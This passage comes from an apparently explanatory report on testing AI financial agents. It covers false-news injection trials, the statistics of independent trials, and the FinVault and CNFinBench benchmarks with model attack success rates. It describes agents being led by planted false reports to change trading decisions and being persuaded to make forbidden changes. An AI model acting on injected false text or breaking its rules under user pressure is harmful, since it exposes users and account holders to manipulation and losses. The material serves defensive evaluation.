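| 2,995 | 0.1% |

These figures require independent trials, and repeated runs on one stock are not independent. If the 60 trials consist of four runs on each of 15 stocks, and every stock gives the same result four times, the operator has really made only 15 trials. The highest compatible rate is then 18%. For partly related runs, the formula for the effective number of forecasters can be adapted to give an approximate number of independent trials:

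*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*),

where *m* is the number of runs per stock and *r* is the correlation between them. With four runs per stock and a correlation of 0.5, the 60 trials are worth 24, and the highest compatible rate is about 12%.

In Wang and Saxena's tests, two false reports each succeeded in all 150 runs, ten on each of 15 stocks. Runs on the same stock are not independent, so Wang and Saxena correctly used 15 stocks as the sample size, which gives a success rate of at least 82% at 95% confidence. Treating all 150 runs as independent would have given at least 98%. Zhang and Stadie similarly calculated their intervals by resampling whole questions, since several forecasts on one question share the same news and the same false article.

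The calculation also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed none of its 108 decisions when the false text had a label, but changed 46% of its decisions when it had none. Even if all 108 decisions had been independent, the formula would have given an upper limit of 2.7% on the failure rate from the labelled trials. More labelled trials would have lowered that limit without revealing the weakness. An adaptive attacker looks for such gaps, so the operator should spend part of the testing budget on new attacks instead of more repetitions.

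### What financial safety benchmarks measure

Existing financial safety benchmarks mostly test whether a user can persuade an agent to break its rules. FinVault contains 31 simulated workplaces for tasks such as approving loans, reviewing payments and handling insurance claims. Each has a working database, so Yang and colleagues can check whether the agent made a forbidden change, which is stronger evidence than a reply that sounds unsafe. They used eight attack techniques on each of 107 weaknesses, for a total of 856 attacks, and added 107 harmless requests.

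The attack success rate ranged from 6.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50% for Qwen3-Max. Yang and colleagues also counted the weaknesses for which at least one of the eight techniques worked, which is closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve:

| Model | Average over all attacks | At least one of eight techniques worked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 21% |
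| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 71% |
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 86% |

Haiku has the lowest average attack success rate, but Sonnet has fewer weaknesses that an attacker could exploit with at least one of the eight techniques. Each technique succeeded against Sonnet 7.4% of the time on average. If the techniques had succeeded independently, at least one would have worked in about 46% of cases, but the actual figure was 21%. Sonnet's failures were therefore concentrated on a few weaknesses, which its developer might be able to fix individually.

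Ding, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Knowledge to Agency*, tested 22 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on CNFinBench, a new benchmark that covers financial knowledge, planning, the use of software tools and compliance. It includes 321 four-turn conversations in which an attacking model adapts its next message to each reply. In the conversations about abuse of access or procedures, the average number of violations rose from 0.25 in the first turn to 0.95 in the second and 1.40 in the fourth.

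GPT-5 scored 99.9 out of 100 on single requests that tested application security, but 44.6 in the corresponding conversations. The two tests use different scoring rules, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the result is still a good reason not to rely on single-request tests when an attacker can reply. Language models did much of the scoring. Ding and colleagues compared the models' scores with those of three financial experts and found an agreement of 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

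Neither benchmark covers the main threat to a forecaster. An agent can refuse every forbidden request and still sell Larkmoor's shares after reading a false report. Claude models had the lowest attack success rates in FinVault, but later Claude models changed many of their decisions in the false-news tests. The comparison is indirect because the versions differ, but it suggests that a good score on one kind of test doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

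Yang and colleagues also count every successful attack equally, however much money it would lose, so their measure would not show whether an order cap had reduced the size of a sale caused by an attack. A benchmark for forecasters could address this by adapting FinVault's method of checking the actual database. It could feed false and genuine news to a system connected to a simulated brokerage account, then record how many shares each report caused the system to trade.
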